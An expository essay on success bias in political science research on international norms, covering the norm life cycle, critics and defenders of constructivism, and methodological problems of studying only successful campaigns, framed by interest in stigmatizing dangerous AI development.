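# Success bias in research on international norms: failed campaigns, harmful norms and the case for stigmatizing dangerous AI

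## What is an international norm, and what is success bias?

An international norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for actors of a given kind, usually states. Examples include the rules that armies do not attack medics and that women vote on the same terms as men. Political scientists have studied how such norms arise and spread since the late 1980s, and the cases they know best are successful campaigns, such as those for the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the ban on anti-personnel landmines. This may be because moral campaigns usually win if determined people keep at them, or because most campaigns lose and scholars and the public have forgotten them. Success bias is the tendency to study norms that took hold and leave out those that failed. The strength of this bias matters to anyone who models a new campaign on old ones, including people who now hope to stop or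 slow dangerous AI development by making it shameful.

### Norms, stigma and taboo

Most research on norms belongs to constructivism, the school of international relations that explains state behaviour partly by shared ideas, identities and norms. Older schools explained it mainly by military and economic power and self-interested bargaining. In their retrospective *When “Old” Constructivism Was New*, Finnemore and Wendt (2024), two of the school's pioneers, repeat the standard example that five North Korean nuclear weapons threaten the United States more than 500 British ones do, because a weapon's effect depends on what people take it to mean. Constructivism grew fast after the end of the Cold War, which no school had foreseen and the older ones struggled to explain. By 2017, a quarter of the scholars in a large survey of the field identified as constructivists.

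Constructivists broadly agree on what a norm is, but the definition is easy to apply too loosely. Jurkovich (2019), in *What Is . . . and Isn’t . . . a Norm?*, says a norm needs three parts: a sense that something ought to happen, a defined actor who ought to do it, and a specific action that others expect of that actor. A community must share the expectation, and it must be precise enough to identify a violator. For example, people widely agree that it is terrible for children to go hungry, and international law even makes states responsible for their people's right to food. But if a community has no common view of who should do what about hunger, Jurkovich counts the conviction as a moral principle, not a norm. Shaming then works badly because there is no specific actor to accuse.

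A norm can exist while states break it. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, therefore look for norms in what governments say as well as in how they act. In the 1990s, for example, the United States kept using landmines in South Korea but continued to explain why it had to. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that it would not have needed to explain this without an emerging norm against landmines.

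Disapproval is the other sign of a norm. Stigma is a mark of disgrace that makes others condemn or shun a practice or an actor. Campaigners for a prohibition usually try to create it. A taboo is a prohibition so strong that people hardly consider breaking it. Scholars apply the term to nuclear and chemical weapons.

### The norm life cycle

Finnemore and Sikkink's article is best known for the "norm life cycle", a model of how a standard spreads from a few campaigners to nearly every government. According to Finnemore and Wendt, the model grew out of an argument between Finnemore and Sikkink. Finnemore's early work dealt with ideas so settled that nobody questions them, while Sikkink, who studied human rights activists, insisted on the importance of the creative and often rule-breaking work of people who promote such ideas. In the model, a norm first emerges through the work of its promoters,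 then cascades through the world's states after a tipping point, and is finally internalized, so that nobody questions it.

New norms emerge through the work of norm entrepreneurs, people or organisations that campaign for others to accept them. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. The committee promoted the first Geneva Convention and its rule that armies treat the wounded and medical staff as neutral. People like Dunant often have little to gain materially, and Finnemore and Sikkink attribute such campaigns to empathy, altruism and commitment to an idea. Norm entrepreneurs rely on persuasion because a network of private organisations can rarely coerce a powerful state.

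Much of norm entrepreneurs' success in persuading people depends on how they describe a practice. Opponents of female circumcision made little progress under that name, since many people value male circumcision. They did much better when they called the practice female genital mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women, which tied it to well-established human rights. Some entrepreneurs deliberately break existing standards, as the suffragettes did when they smashed windows and went on hunger strike. All of them need some organisation to work from. They usually also need to get the new standard into treaties or the rules of international bodies before it can spread widely, though women's suffrage spread without this step.

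If the entrepreneurs win over a critical mass of governments, the norm reaches a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink report that this rarely happens before about one third of all states have adopted the norm. By May 1997, about 60 states, roughly a third of the total, had backed a ban on landmines. Some states' support also matters more than others'. A ban without the countries that made or used landmines would have achieved little, so the decisions of France and Britain to support it in mid-1997 may have mattered more than the addition of two states would suggest. The norm spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty. However, the one-third figure describes only norms that did tip. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody had yet explained why norms tip, or how to predict where and when they will.

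After the tipping point, the norm enters a cascade, in which governments adopt it faster and with less pressure from their own citizens. This happens mainly through socialization, in which states that have already adopted the norm, international organisations and campaign networks praise governments that follow and criticise those that hold out, sometimes adding sanctions or material rewards. Governments give way partly because they want other states to regard them as legitimate, which also affects how their own citizens judge them. They also want to belong, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. Norm entrepreneurs keep working during the cascade. After the first Geneva Convention, for example, the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers, and it collected and publicised reports of violations.

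Internalization is the final stage of a norm's development, when people follow the norm without thinking about it. Norms become internalized largely through professional training, which instils values along with technique, and through habit. Few people now debate whether women should vote or whether slavery is useful. Internalized norms are the most powerful and the hardest to notice, because people rarely argue about them.

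### Women's suffrage as the worked example

Finnemore and Sikkink illustrate the model chiefly with women's suffrage. They date the norm's emergence from 1848, when campaigners met at Seneca Falls in the United States. Twenty states had adopted women's suffrage by 1930, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. These figures come from *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, 1997), which analysed 133 countries between 1890 and 1990 and found that national politics and organisations mattered less as the century went on, while international links mattered more. Before 1930 no country had given women the vote without strong pressure from domestic suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries did so without any. This matches the change of mechanism in the model, but it is not an independent test, because Finnemore and Sikkink already knew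 this study when they developed the model.

Later work complicates the example. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, counts more than thirty countries with equal suffrage by 1930. If there were about sixty states at the time, as Finnemore and Sikkink's arithmetic implies, the norm had passed the one-third mark well before the supposed tipping point. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a country, since Teele's early adopters include several that became part of the Soviet Union.

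How women got the vote is a bigger problem for the model than when they got it. In 28 percent of the countries that enfranchised women, a conqueror or a colonial power imposed the reform, which is neither persuasion nor imitation. The largest group, 44 percent, extended the vote gradually after some men already had it, and Teele credits suffrage movements there, together with politicians who expected women to vote for their party. She also finds considerable international influence after 1945, and every new constitution since 1950 that gave men the vote has included women on the same terms. Something like a cascade did take place, but governments joined it for more reasons than the wish to belong, so campaigners would read too much into the curve if they took it as a record of moral persuasion.

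### What the model was built from

Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that many emergent norms fail to reach a tipping point and so never complete the cycle. They gave one example, the temperance movement against alcohol. It was a powerful campaign, and many of its organisers had also worked against slavery or for women's suffrage. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that it failed because of the norm's content. In this view, which Sikkink had developed with Margaret Keck, norms that protect vulnerable people from bodily harm or demand equality before the law appeal to people in most cultures, but a norm against drinking does not. That may be right, but one failure and two successes are weak evidence for it.

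The worry about success bias starts with how they built the model, which was by generalizing from other scholars' published studies of norms. To find out what a new norm needs, they looked at accounts of successful norm creation and found two common elements, entrepreneurs and an organisation for them to work from, both of which the temperance movement also had.

Finnemore and Sikkink were trying to settle whether norms affect states at all, which many of their colleagues in the 1990s doubted. For illustration, they picked fields where an effect would be surprising: women's rights, in which states had no obvious interest, and the laws of war, where governments guard their freedom of action most closely. A few well-documented successes in such fields are good evidence that norms can matter, but they do not show how often campaigns for new norms succeed, and the article contains no count of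 attempts.

### Selection by outcome, by content and by date

Complaints about bias in norm research often conflate several ways of choosing cases. Success bias means selecting cases by outcome, as when a scholar writes about the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage but not about temperance. Liberal bias means selecting cases by content. It is the tendency to study norms that liberal Western scholars approve of, such as the one against whaling, and to leave out illiberal or harmful ones, such as a right to bear arms. A scholar can also end the study when a norm is adopted. For instance, a history of American slavery that ends with abolition misses Jim Crow, the regime of racial segregation that followed in the South.

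Correcting one of these biases does not correct the others. A historian who adds temperance to a list of successful campaigns can compare a failure with the successes, but is still studying well-meaning reformers. A history of how empires came to regard racial hierarchy as proper would cover a harmful norm, but it would still be a study of a norm that succeeded.

These distortions can run in different directions. Leaving out failed campaigns makes campaigning look more effective than it is, and ending the study once a norm is adopted makes victories look more durable than they are. Leaving out harmful norms could make campaigning look less effective than it is, if those norms spread easily, and could also make campaigners look more benign than they are.

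One obvious source of selection by content is the scholars' own sympathies. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that no norm is bad to the people who promote it, and that beliefs in imperialism, racial superiority and the divine right of kings were once powerful norms. Their definition therefore includes harmful norms, but the field mostly studied other norms. An essay published by E-IR, a website on international relations, describes an "enduring bias" in constructivist research towards norms that its readers would call good. Mende (2022) writes that norm research has only recently acknowledged its Western bias.

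Constructivism may have attracted hopeful scholars because it implies that if people constructed an unjust institution, they can also take it apart. Finnemore and Wendt acknowledge this "normative slope", though they deny that constructivism has a political programme.

Lake (2025), in *Can Progressives Learn from Constructivist Theories of International Relations?*, makes the complaint about timing from inside the discipline. He says that constructivists on average share the progressive norms they write about, and that "we study norm cascades, but not reversals". He argues that reversals happen because people under moral pressure may conform in public but keep their old beliefs, so an apparently settled norm can reverse suddenly once a few of them speak up.

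Lake's remark is too sweeping as a description of current research. *The Oxford Handbook of Norms Research in International Relations* (Gholiagha, Orchard and Wiener 2026) has a six-chapter section on the strength of norms and their erosion, the weakening of norms already in place. Judging by their titles, only one of the handbook's 55 chapters, by Zoltán Búzás, is mainly about norms that fail to emerge. Titles are a rough measure, and other chapters may well discuss failures, but the proportions suggest that scholars have studied what happens to norms after adoption more than they have studied campaigns that failed to get a norm adopted.

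## Who says norm research is biased, and is the charge fair?

The charge of success bias is nearly as old as constructivist research on norms. An early version appeared in *The Culture of National Security* (1996), the book that did most to establish that research. Its editor, Peter Katzenstein, wanted to show that norms and identities shape military policy, a subject where the older schools of international relations were strongest. Paul Kowert and Jeffrey Legro made the charge in the twelfth chapter, where they criticised the essays that came before it.

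### "The norm that worked"

Kowert and Legro wrote that norm research had a bias toward "the norm that worked". Most studies, including those in the same book as their essay, covered one norm or a handful, usually ones with obvious effects. They argued that scholars also needed to study norms that had failed or fallen out of use to learn how norms work. Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald's essay in the book explained how nuclear and chemical weapons became taboo, and Kowert and Legro suggested a companion study of weapons taboos that did not take hold.

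They also thought the field had too many norms to choose from. States are subject to many norms at once, and some conflict. Finnemore's essay in the book, for example, traced the rise of humanitarian norms, which can conflict with respect for sovereignty. If states send troops to protect foreigners, a scholar can credit the humanitarian norm, and if they stay home, the scholar can credit sovereignty. Kowert and Legro concluded that anyone looking back can almost always find a norm to explain what happened. This makes the first problem worse, because a scholar who starts from an outcome and searches for the norm behind it will rarely find one that failed.

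Kowert and Legro criticised the new research but thought it promising. They said a similar problem affected rival schools, which often inferred what states wanted from what states had done. In a 1997 article on why some limits on warfare held in the Second World War and others did not, Legro listed three biases in research on norms. Scholars concentrated on norms that had worked, favoured international norms over the beliefs of particular countries and organisations, and paid too little attention to rival explanations. Each bias would tend to make international norms look more influential than they were.

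In *The Constructive Turn in International Relations Theory*, Checkel (1998) reviewed Katzenstein's book alongside one by Finnemore and one by Audie Klotz on the struggle against apartheid. He accepted that the three books had shown that norms matter. But he wrote that constructivists typically failed to explain where norms came from, how they changed or why they affected some countries more than others. He praised Klotz for comparing several countries, since many other constructivists had studied only a single country or issue.

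### Good norms, and whose norms

Checkel also complained that constructivists wrote mostly about norms they thought good, and several later critics took up the complaint. Amitav Acharya objected in 2004 that scholars tended to describe good global norms overcoming bad local beliefs. He argued that many local beliefs are part of a legitimate local moral order, and that local leaders usually reshape a foreign norm to fit that order instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. If he is right, it is harder to sort norms into successes and failures, because a norm that is reshaped locally has partly succeeded and partly failed.

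Other critics asked whose campaigns scholars had noticed. Fiona Adamson pointed out in 2005 that political Islam also has activists who work across borders to spread their ideas of proper conduct. Gregorio Bettiza and Filippo Dionigi (2014) used the phrase "liberal bias" in the title of a paper on two cases of Islamic norm entrepreneurs. In the same year, Ayşe Zarakol criticised accounts in which non-Western states learn norms from the West.

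Critics often made the complaints about content and outcome together. When Price answered them in 2008, he described the accusation as one of bias "in favor of good norms that worked". *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Engelkamp, Glaab and Renner, 2014) quotes the phrase as part of a heated exchange among German scholars. In 2012, Engelkamp, Glaab and Renner had accused constructivists of favouring dominant and seemingly global norms, both in the cases they picked and in the concepts they used. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann replied in 2013, and the 2014 article answered them.

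According to Engelkamp and colleagues, constructivists explain the people who promote global norms by their empathy, altruism and readiness to persuade, but hardly ever use such terms for people who resisted those norms in colonies and former colonies. They cite Siba Grovogui's work on the anti-colonial struggle in Haiti, where people developed an idea of human rights that gave more weight to the basic needs of all excluded people. A history of human rights that follows only Western campaigners would miss the Haitians or mention them only as recipients of the norm.

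Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, as quoted by their critics, thought those critics had read the field carelessly. They said that scholars of socialization do examine pressure and coercion, and that scholars of persuasion treat it as "a highly improbable occurrence". They conceded that many articles either make no moral judgement about how norms spread or quietly approve of it. They thought this usually came from the researchers' own political experience, not from a lack of reflection. They also accused their critics of the opposite bias, saying they treated local values "like a protected species".

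Both sides accept that much of the research implicitly approves of the norms it describes, and this agreement matters more than their dispute. Engelkamp and colleagues deny ever having said that the field ignores power, so the dispute on that point was partly a misunderstanding. The two sides do disagree about whether scholars have faced up to their implicit approval of norms. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann cited a 2008 volume edited by Price as a sign of progress, but Price had expressly set aside the moral assumptions inside constructivist explanations and asked instead what evidence can contribute to ethics. In *‘Writing Norms’*, a later conference paper, Glaab and Engelkamp argue that scholars' own publications make a one-way flow of norms from the West to everyone else seem natural.

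### The evidence for the charge

One could test the charge of bias by listing the norms that scholars have studied and comparing them with the norms that campaigners have proposed. Kowert and Legro gave no such count when they made the charge, and Price gave none when he answered it. The charge rests on the critics' reading of the literature, which they know well. But most of them were also arguing for a different kind of research, and people who rely on memory tend to recall famous studies of famous norms.

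Better evidence comes from scholars who describe how they chose their own cases. In *Transnational Advocacy Networks*, a 2018 essay collection, Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito note that "advocacy" could mean promoting any cause. They say they follow the main currents of the literature and cover advocacy with emancipatory aims, such as the human rights movement. They are openly selecting cases by content, and they describe the same selection in the wider literature.

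The evidence of selection by outcome is similar, though it comes from a critic. The introduction to *Against International Relations Norms*, published on E-International Relations, says that constructivists usually start from an established norm with a visible effect on behaviour, then trace how entrepreneurs spread it and local actors absorb it. This method excludes norms that never became established. Finnemore and Sikkink built their model of the norm life cycle in much this way.

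The field's defenders accept much of this. In *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, Price (2003) reviewed seven books on private campaigners who work across borders. He agreed that most research had covered campaigns with admirable aims and at least some success. He also found almost no work on campaigns aimed at China, which he counted among the hardest cases, and called this a significant gap. The two sides therefore agree fairly well on what scholars studied, and they disagree mainly about whether that focus was a mistake.

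### Why early constructivists studied successes

The best defence of the early choice of cases is that constructivists faced scepticism. Finnemore and Wendt remember that getting senior colleagues to take constructivist ideas seriously was hard and sometimes unpleasant. In 1988 Robert Keohane, a leading scholar of international institutions, said that the critics of his own approach had made telling points but had no coherent research programme. Finnemore and Wendt say that empirical studies did more than social theory to win the argument.

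One hard case can be enough to show that norms matter. Price's favourite example is Matthew Evangelista's study of scientists who pressed for arms control during the Cold War, working with colleagues on the other side. The Soviet Union was an unlikely place for them to succeed because its centralised government gave outsiders few ways in. Evangelista looked at Soviet policy on missile defence, nuclear testing and conventional forces, and weighed the scientists' influence against that of the Soviet military, American behaviour and the economy. Price found his account the most convincing of the seven books because it took these other explanations seriously. If Evangelista is right, private campaigners can change a great power's security policy, however many other campaigns failed.

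Price therefore considered the complaint about failed and "bad" campaigns "not damning" as a point about method, and a "red herring" as a point about theory. He thought that sceptics, who believe moral campaigns are futile or a cover for self-interest, should study the cases that support their view. He added that the theory is not limited to good causes and could be applied to the National Rifle Association or neo-Nazi groups as readily as to Greenpeace. The critics had not yet used such cases to build a rival theory.

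This defence does not help someone who wants to know which methods work, as Price admits in the same article. For example, campaigners often accept a weak treaty in the hope that states will strengthen it later, and the books he reviewed contain cases where this seemed to work. He says scholars would also have to study weak agreements that languished or faded away to confirm that the strategy is good, and he grants that the complaint about missing failures has "some merit" here.

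Price has the same difficulty judging whether compromise helps campaigns. Ann Marie Clark attributes the success of the human rights organisation Amnesty International to its preference for principle over expedient deals. Fredrik Galtung describes how Transparency International, which fights corruption, succeeded by building coalitions for reform instead of exposing wrongdoers. Each account may be right about its own organisation, but they imply contradictory advice for a new campaign. Price says only a systematic comparison of successes with failures could settle the matter.

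Price also asks whether the 1990s were an anomaly in which campaigners had unusual luck. Left-of-centre governments came to power across the Western democracies then, and states agreed to the landmine ban, the International Criminal Court and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. If the decade was an anomaly, even a scholar who carefully compared the best-known campaigns with failures from the same years could be misled, because successes and failures alike had the same favourable conditions.

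Price's last argument is moral. He says that if theories that rule out moral progress between states from the start had prevailed, people would presumably still be excusing slavery and torture, so the burden of proof should lie with the sceptics. That is a good reason not to dismiss a campaign before it has begun, but it has no bearing on the campaign's chances of success.

### Exceptions and later work

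The critics' description never fitted the whole field. In 1990, six years before Kowert and Legro's chapter, Ethan Nadelmann compared global prohibitions that worked well, such as the one on piracy, with ones that worked badly, such as the one on drugs. Price credits Keck and Sikkink's *Activists beyond Borders* (1998), the best-known book on international advocacy networks, with considering failures. Other scholars have since filled some of the gaps in content, and the introduction on E-International Relations names Clifford Bob's 2012 book on the global right wing as a partial corrective.

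Statistical research can also avoid relying on famous cases. In the collection edited by Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito, Amanda Murdie and colleagues summarise their work on "shaming", the public criticism of governments over human rights. Using a sample of more than a thousand international organisations, they found that shaming led to significant improvements in people's protection from abuses such as torture and killing. They also found that practices improve when domestic and international campaigners work together. Studies of many countries can include governments that ignored the criticism as well as those that gave way, so they are much less open than selected case studies to the complaint that cases are chosen for their outcomes. However, these results concern human rights, where the main norms already exist, so they do not show how often attempts to establish a new norm fail.

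The charge is fairest against the case studies of the 1990s, which dealt largely with successful norms that their authors admired. It is much less fair to current work on how governments contest norms and how norms decay. The charge still has merit when it comes to campaigns that never produced a norm. Only one of the 55 chapter titles in the 2026 handbook of norms research is mainly on that subject, which suggests that Kowert and Legro's request has had only a modest response.

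### Do scholars underrate campaigners?

Sikkink argues that scholars and activists now make the opposite mistake and underrate what advocacy achieves. In her chapter for Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito, she attributes this to what she and Keck called the "information paradox". As campaigners get better at gathering and publishing evidence of an abuse, the public sees more of it and the world seems to be getting worse. Critics then cite the campaigners' own reports as proof that campaigning does not work.

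Rising standards are also part of the problem, along with more reporting. In the 1990s activists grouped many kinds of mistreatment together as violence against women. Some women who had regarded beatings by their husbands as normal then began to report them. Similarly, once the law counts rape within marriage as rape, recorded rapes can increase even if men behave as before.

Sikkink is most concerned with how this affects statistics. For two widely used measures, the Political Terror Scale and the CIRI index, coders read the yearly country reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department and score each country on torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment. World averages on both measures stayed almost flat from the late 1970s to 2010, and many scholars took this as evidence that the human rights movement had failed. But the early reports were short and drew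 on few sources, and State Department officials often relied on what the governments themselves told them. The later reports were much more thorough. The CIRI index can also miss real progress. A state that goes from 200 unlawful killings a year to 80 keeps the same score for killings, because the index registers improvement only below 50.

Brazil is Sikkink's main example. The country was under military rule until 1985 and elected a president by popular vote in 1989. Its average score on the Political Terror Scale, where a higher number is worse, rose from three in the 1970s and 1980s to four from the 1990s to 2013. Yet a 2007 Brazilian government report found that the state rarely killed its political opponents after 1979 and that disappearances ended with military rule. Sikkink argues that the score worsened because early human rights reports dealt with political prisoners, while later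 ones also covered police violence against criminal suspects and killings by landowners' gunmen whom the authorities failed to prosecute.

In 2014, Christopher Fariss tried to correct for rising standards by combining the two scales with records of specific events. He found that countries which ratified the United Nations convention against torture protected people better afterwards. Some earlier studies had linked ratification to more torture. Sikkink is scathing about one of these, which held that governments ratified the convention to warn their citizens that they meant to torture them. She asked one of its authors about this at a lunch and learned that they had not checked whether such governments at least announced the ratification in the official newspaper.

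Sikkink makes a convincing case that measures based on these reports understate progress, but it is harder to know by how much. Human rights groups did not collect figures on police violence against ordinary suspects in Brazil in the 1970s and 1980s, so she admits that nobody knows whether the police now kill more people or fewer. Her argument is about how well scholars measure the effects of norms that most governments already accept, so it does not answer Kowert and Legro's complaint about which norms scholars choose to study. Scholars could easily overrate a campaign's chance of establishing a norm and also underrate the good that an established norm does.

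### The limits of moral persuasion

Lake is more pessimistic about what campaigners gain even when they seem to win. His main example of people conforming in public while keeping their old beliefs is the spread of diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in the United States. He says that early in this century people became suspicious of organisations without such programmes. Then Donald Trump openly defied the norms behind the programmes, others followed, and it turned out that many people had never accepted those norms. Lake thinks moral criticism itself bred resentment, because people who hear that their beliefs are immoral feel demeaned and may hold those beliefs more firmly. He sees something similar abroad, where human rights appeared to spread in the 1990s and 2000s but now face a backlash led by China, Russia and other autocracies.

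His short essay doesn't measure what people believed before or after. Some of those who abandoned the programmes may have been conforming insincerely again, this time to a hostile government, rather than revealing what they had believed all along. But many success stories infer from a rule's adoption that people were persuaded, and his argument does weaken that inference. If companies adopted a rule mainly to avoid criticism, campaigners who copy the original campaign's moral arguments may be copying something that had little to do with its success.

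Lake advises progressives to rely less on moral criticism and talk more about material benefits, such as wider medical insurance. Constructivists need not object to this. Finnemore and Wendt say that most constructivists accept that people act on both calculations of interest and a sense of what is proper. Price noted in 2003 that campaigners had long used boycotts and public shaming to make a practice less worthwhile for people they could not persuade.

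## How does studying only successes distort conclusions?

Political scientists call choosing cases by their outcome "selection on the dependent variable". The dependent variable is whatever a scholar wants to explain, such as whether a norm took hold. A scholar who studies only successful norms can list the features they share, but failed campaigns may have had the same features. Methodologists had already criticized research on revolutions, wars and economic growth for this problem when Kowert and Legro complained about "the norm that worked".

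### Labour repression and economic growth

*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) describes an example from research on economic growth. Scholars trying to explain why a few developing countries grew much faster than the rest usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled workers during the years of fastest growth, and several scholars concluded that weak or obedient unions helped economies grow. This was plausible, partly because disciplined labour appeals to foreign investors.

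Geddes tested the idea across developing countries, leaving out communist countries, very small ones, rich oil exporters and those with long civil wars. She scored each country's labour repression from 1, where unions were free and often went on strike, to 4, where the government banned or fully controlled them or workers faced severe violence. She then compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, repression went with faster growth and accounted statistically for 56 percent of the differences in growth. In the full sample it accounted for only 7 percent, and growth was very slightly lower where repression was higher. The pattern that had suggested the theory did not hold in the full sample, but Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory, since other factors might have hidden a real effect.

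The East Asian result shows that scholars can select by outcome without meaning to. A specialist on the region might study all its countries, but growth there averaged 5.2 percent a year, compared with 1.0 percent in Africa, so choosing the region largely meant choosing fast growth. Similarly, a scholar who studied every human rights campaign of the 1990s would be selecting partly by outcome if campaigners had unusual luck in that decade, as Price wondered.

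A study's end date can mislead in much the same way. The economist Albert Hirschman argued from Chile's experience that inflation comes under control once the groups competing for national income see that the fight is futile. His figures ended in 1961, when inflation had fallen from 33 percent in 1959 to 5 and then 10 percent. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that anyone had learned this lesson. She attributed the two years of lower inflation to the policies of a conservative president who had won with 31 percent of the vote. A historian who ends the study of a norm when governments sign the treaty risks the same mistake.

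### A hundred invented campaigns

Finnemore and Sikkink were probably right that entrepreneurs and organisational platforms are common in successful campaigns. But failed campaigns may have had them just as often, so a campaigner cannot conclude from this that a skilled leader or a well-run organisation improves the odds. The studies Finnemore and Sikkink drew on also stress chance and favourable events, which a new campaign cannot copy.

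Suppose 20 of 100 campaigns for new norms succeed, and 18 of those 20 had skilled norm entrepreneurs. A scholar who studied only the successes would find such people in 90 percent of them and might advise every new campaign to recruit some. Whether this is good advice depends on how many of the 80 failures also had skilled norm entrepreneurs.

| Failures with skilled entrepreneurs (invented) | Success rate with them | Success rate without them |
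|---|---|---|
| 40 of 80 | 18 of 58 (31%) | 2 of 42 (5%) |
| 72 of 80 | 18 of 90 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 78 of 80 | 18 of 96 (19%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

If 40 of the failures had skilled entrepreneurs, campaigns with them succeeded about six times as often as campaigns without. If 72 had them, both groups succeeded equally often, and if 78 had them, campaigns without them succeeded more often. The 20 successes are the same in all three cases, so studying them alone cannot show which case is real.

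Even when entrepreneurs look most valuable, more than two thirds of the campaigns that have them fail. Readers of success stories can easily miss this, because "nine in ten successful campaigns had skilled leaders" sounds a lot like "nine in ten campaigns with skilled leaders succeed".

Even critics of selection by outcome can forget to compare the two success rates. Sekhon's *Quality Meets Quantity* shows this with another of Geddes's examples. In 1979 the sociologist Theda Skocpol argued, mainly from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, that foreign military threats help cause revolutions. Geddes tested this on nine Latin American countries that had the social conditions Skocpol's theory required. She found seven serious military defeats with no revolution in the next twenty years, two revolutions with no such defeat before them, and only one case that fitted the theory, Bolivia's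 revolution of 1952. She concluded that this cast doubt on the theory.

Sekhon calculated that a revolution followed one defeat in eight. He divided the record without defeats into twenty-year periods and, on deliberately cautious assumptions, found a revolution in only about one in eighteen. Geddes's own figures therefore give some support to Skocpol, if Skocpol meant that threats make revolution more likely and not that they always cause it, but the support is weak because the higher rate rests on a single case, Bolivia.

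Sekhon also warns that a difference in rates may not be causal. For example, weak states may be more likely both to be attacked and to have revolutions. Similarly, skilled entrepreneurs may prefer causes that were likely to win anyway. The gap between 31 and 5 percent in the invented example would then exaggerate how much the entrepreneurs contribute.

### Does the bias always flatter campaigners?

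Statisticians usually warn that studying only successes makes a supposed cause look less powerful than it is. King, Keohane and Verba (1994), in *Determining What to Observe*, a chapter of their textbook on research design, say that if every case has the same outcome, "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about its causes without looking at other cases. If outcomes vary somewhat but are all near the top of the range, scholars will usually underestimate the cause's effect.

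In one example, a business student wants to know whether accounting courses raise starting salaries. Each course actually adds about $10,000, but the student looks only at graduates who earned at least $100,000 and concludes that a course adds about $5,000. Graduates who took few accounting courses got into the sample only if something else had raised their pay, so in this sample they earn nearly as much as those who took many.

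Geddes noticed that statisticians and case-study researchers can draw opposite conclusions, both wrong, from the same sample. Among the five fast-growing economies, the more repressive ones did not grow faster, so a careless statistician would have concluded that repression had no effect. Case-study researchers saw that all five had both repression and growth, and concluded that repression caused growth. Research on norms has relied heavily on case studies, so its scholars are more likely to make the second mistake and treat whatever the successes share as a cause.

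King and colleagues describe another way to overestimate an effect. A cause may matter more in some cases than in others, and scholars who pick the cases where it mattered most will exaggerate its average effect. Early constructivists were especially vulnerable to this error because they were looking for clear examples of norms changing what states did.

Scholars of military deterrence have tended to make the reverse mistake. They have often studied acute crises, which arise only after deterrence has failed at an earlier stage, and left out cases where a threat prevented a crisis altogether. This can easily lead them to underrate deterrence. Similarly, someone who judged the nuclear taboo only by the crises in which leaders considered using nuclear weapons would miss all the times when the idea never occurred to them.

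Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out failures in a 2016 study of American states. Critics had complained that research on policy diffusion, the spread of policies from one government to another, had a "pro-innovation bias" towards policies that caught on. One review of that research covered studies of 23 policies, and on average just over 29 of the 50 states had adopted each one. Karch and colleagues studied interstate compacts, formal agreements that states can join to deal with a shared problem, which allowed them to include every national compact, popular or not. Of the 43 compacts, eight had at least 41 members and 20 had ten or fewer, including five with only one. All 50 states joined the original compact on juveniles, but only Illinois, Michigan and Nebraska joined one on insurance receivership.

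They used a statistical method called event history analysis to estimate what made a state more likely to join a compact. They ran the analysis on all 43 compacts and on the 19 with at least 20 members, which resemble the policies in a typical diffusion study. Some influences were weaker in the full set. The effect of neighbouring states' membership was more than twice as large among the 19 as among all 43, and the effect of a compact's complexity was more than four times as large.

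Other influences were stronger in the full set of 43 compacts. The number of states that had already joined had almost twice as large an effect as it did among the popular compacts. Professional associations and interest groups, such as the Council of State Governments, had helped develop some compacts, and their involvement had a significant positive effect in the full set but no detectable effect among the popular ones.

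The finding about associations is the most relevant to norms, because associations are the closest thing in the study to norm entrepreneurs with an organisational platform. Anyone who looked only at popular compacts would have concluded that associations were useless. Including failures in research on norms could therefore make campaigners look more effective in some respects, while also showing that they lose more often.

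Karch and colleagues advise caution because compacts differ from ordinary state policies. Compacts differ even more from international norms, since American states share a constitution and a national government and are not military rivals. A compact also has to be drafted before any state can join it, so even this unusually complete list omits ideas that were never drafted. The study is good evidence that leaving out failures can change the results a great deal, and in more than one direction, but its figures can't be used to estimate how much scholars have misjudged campaigns to ban a weapon.

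### What successes alone can show

Some methodologists think the warnings about selection went too far. Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, a Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, defends selection by outcome as a way to test whether a condition is necessary. A condition is necessary if the outcome never happens without it, and sufficient if the outcome always follows it. A scholar can test whether skilled entrepreneurs are necessary for success by collecting successful campaigns and checking whether any lacked them. Testing whether they are sufficient requires collecting campaigns that had them, and checking whether any failed. In the invented example, two campaigns succeeded without skilled entrepreneurs, which is enough to show that they are not necessary, without examining the 80 failures.

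Dion argues that critics often treated claims about necessary conditions as claims about sufficient ones. Frederic Deyo, for example, called a quiescent labour force a prerequisite of development in East Asia. His claim can be true even if some countries repressed their workers and stayed poor. Skocpol's book contains both kinds of claim. If Geddes classified the cases correctly, Skocpol was wrong that foreign threat is necessary for revolution, because Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without first losing a war. A looser definition of foreign threat might cover both countries. Geddes objected that it would also add dozens of cases in which a threatened country had no revolution, but Dion replies that those cases are irrelevant to whether threats are necessary.

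Finnemore and Sikkink also claim that everyone who promotes a norm internationally needs some organisational platform. Successful campaigns are the right evidence for testing whether a platform is necessary. But a necessary condition can still be useless as advice. For example, every campaign needs somebody to start it, including the ones that fail. To find out whether campaigns fail because they lack a platform, scholars have to study failed campaigns.

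Scholars of successful norms might also defend their choice of cases by saying that they want to explain only those norms and make no claim about the rest. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, do not think scholars can escape the problem just by taking no interest in the other cases. They do have some sympathy with scholars who study extreme cases, and they point out that researchers must settle what they want to explain and which cases belong in the comparison before anyone can tell whether a sample is biased.

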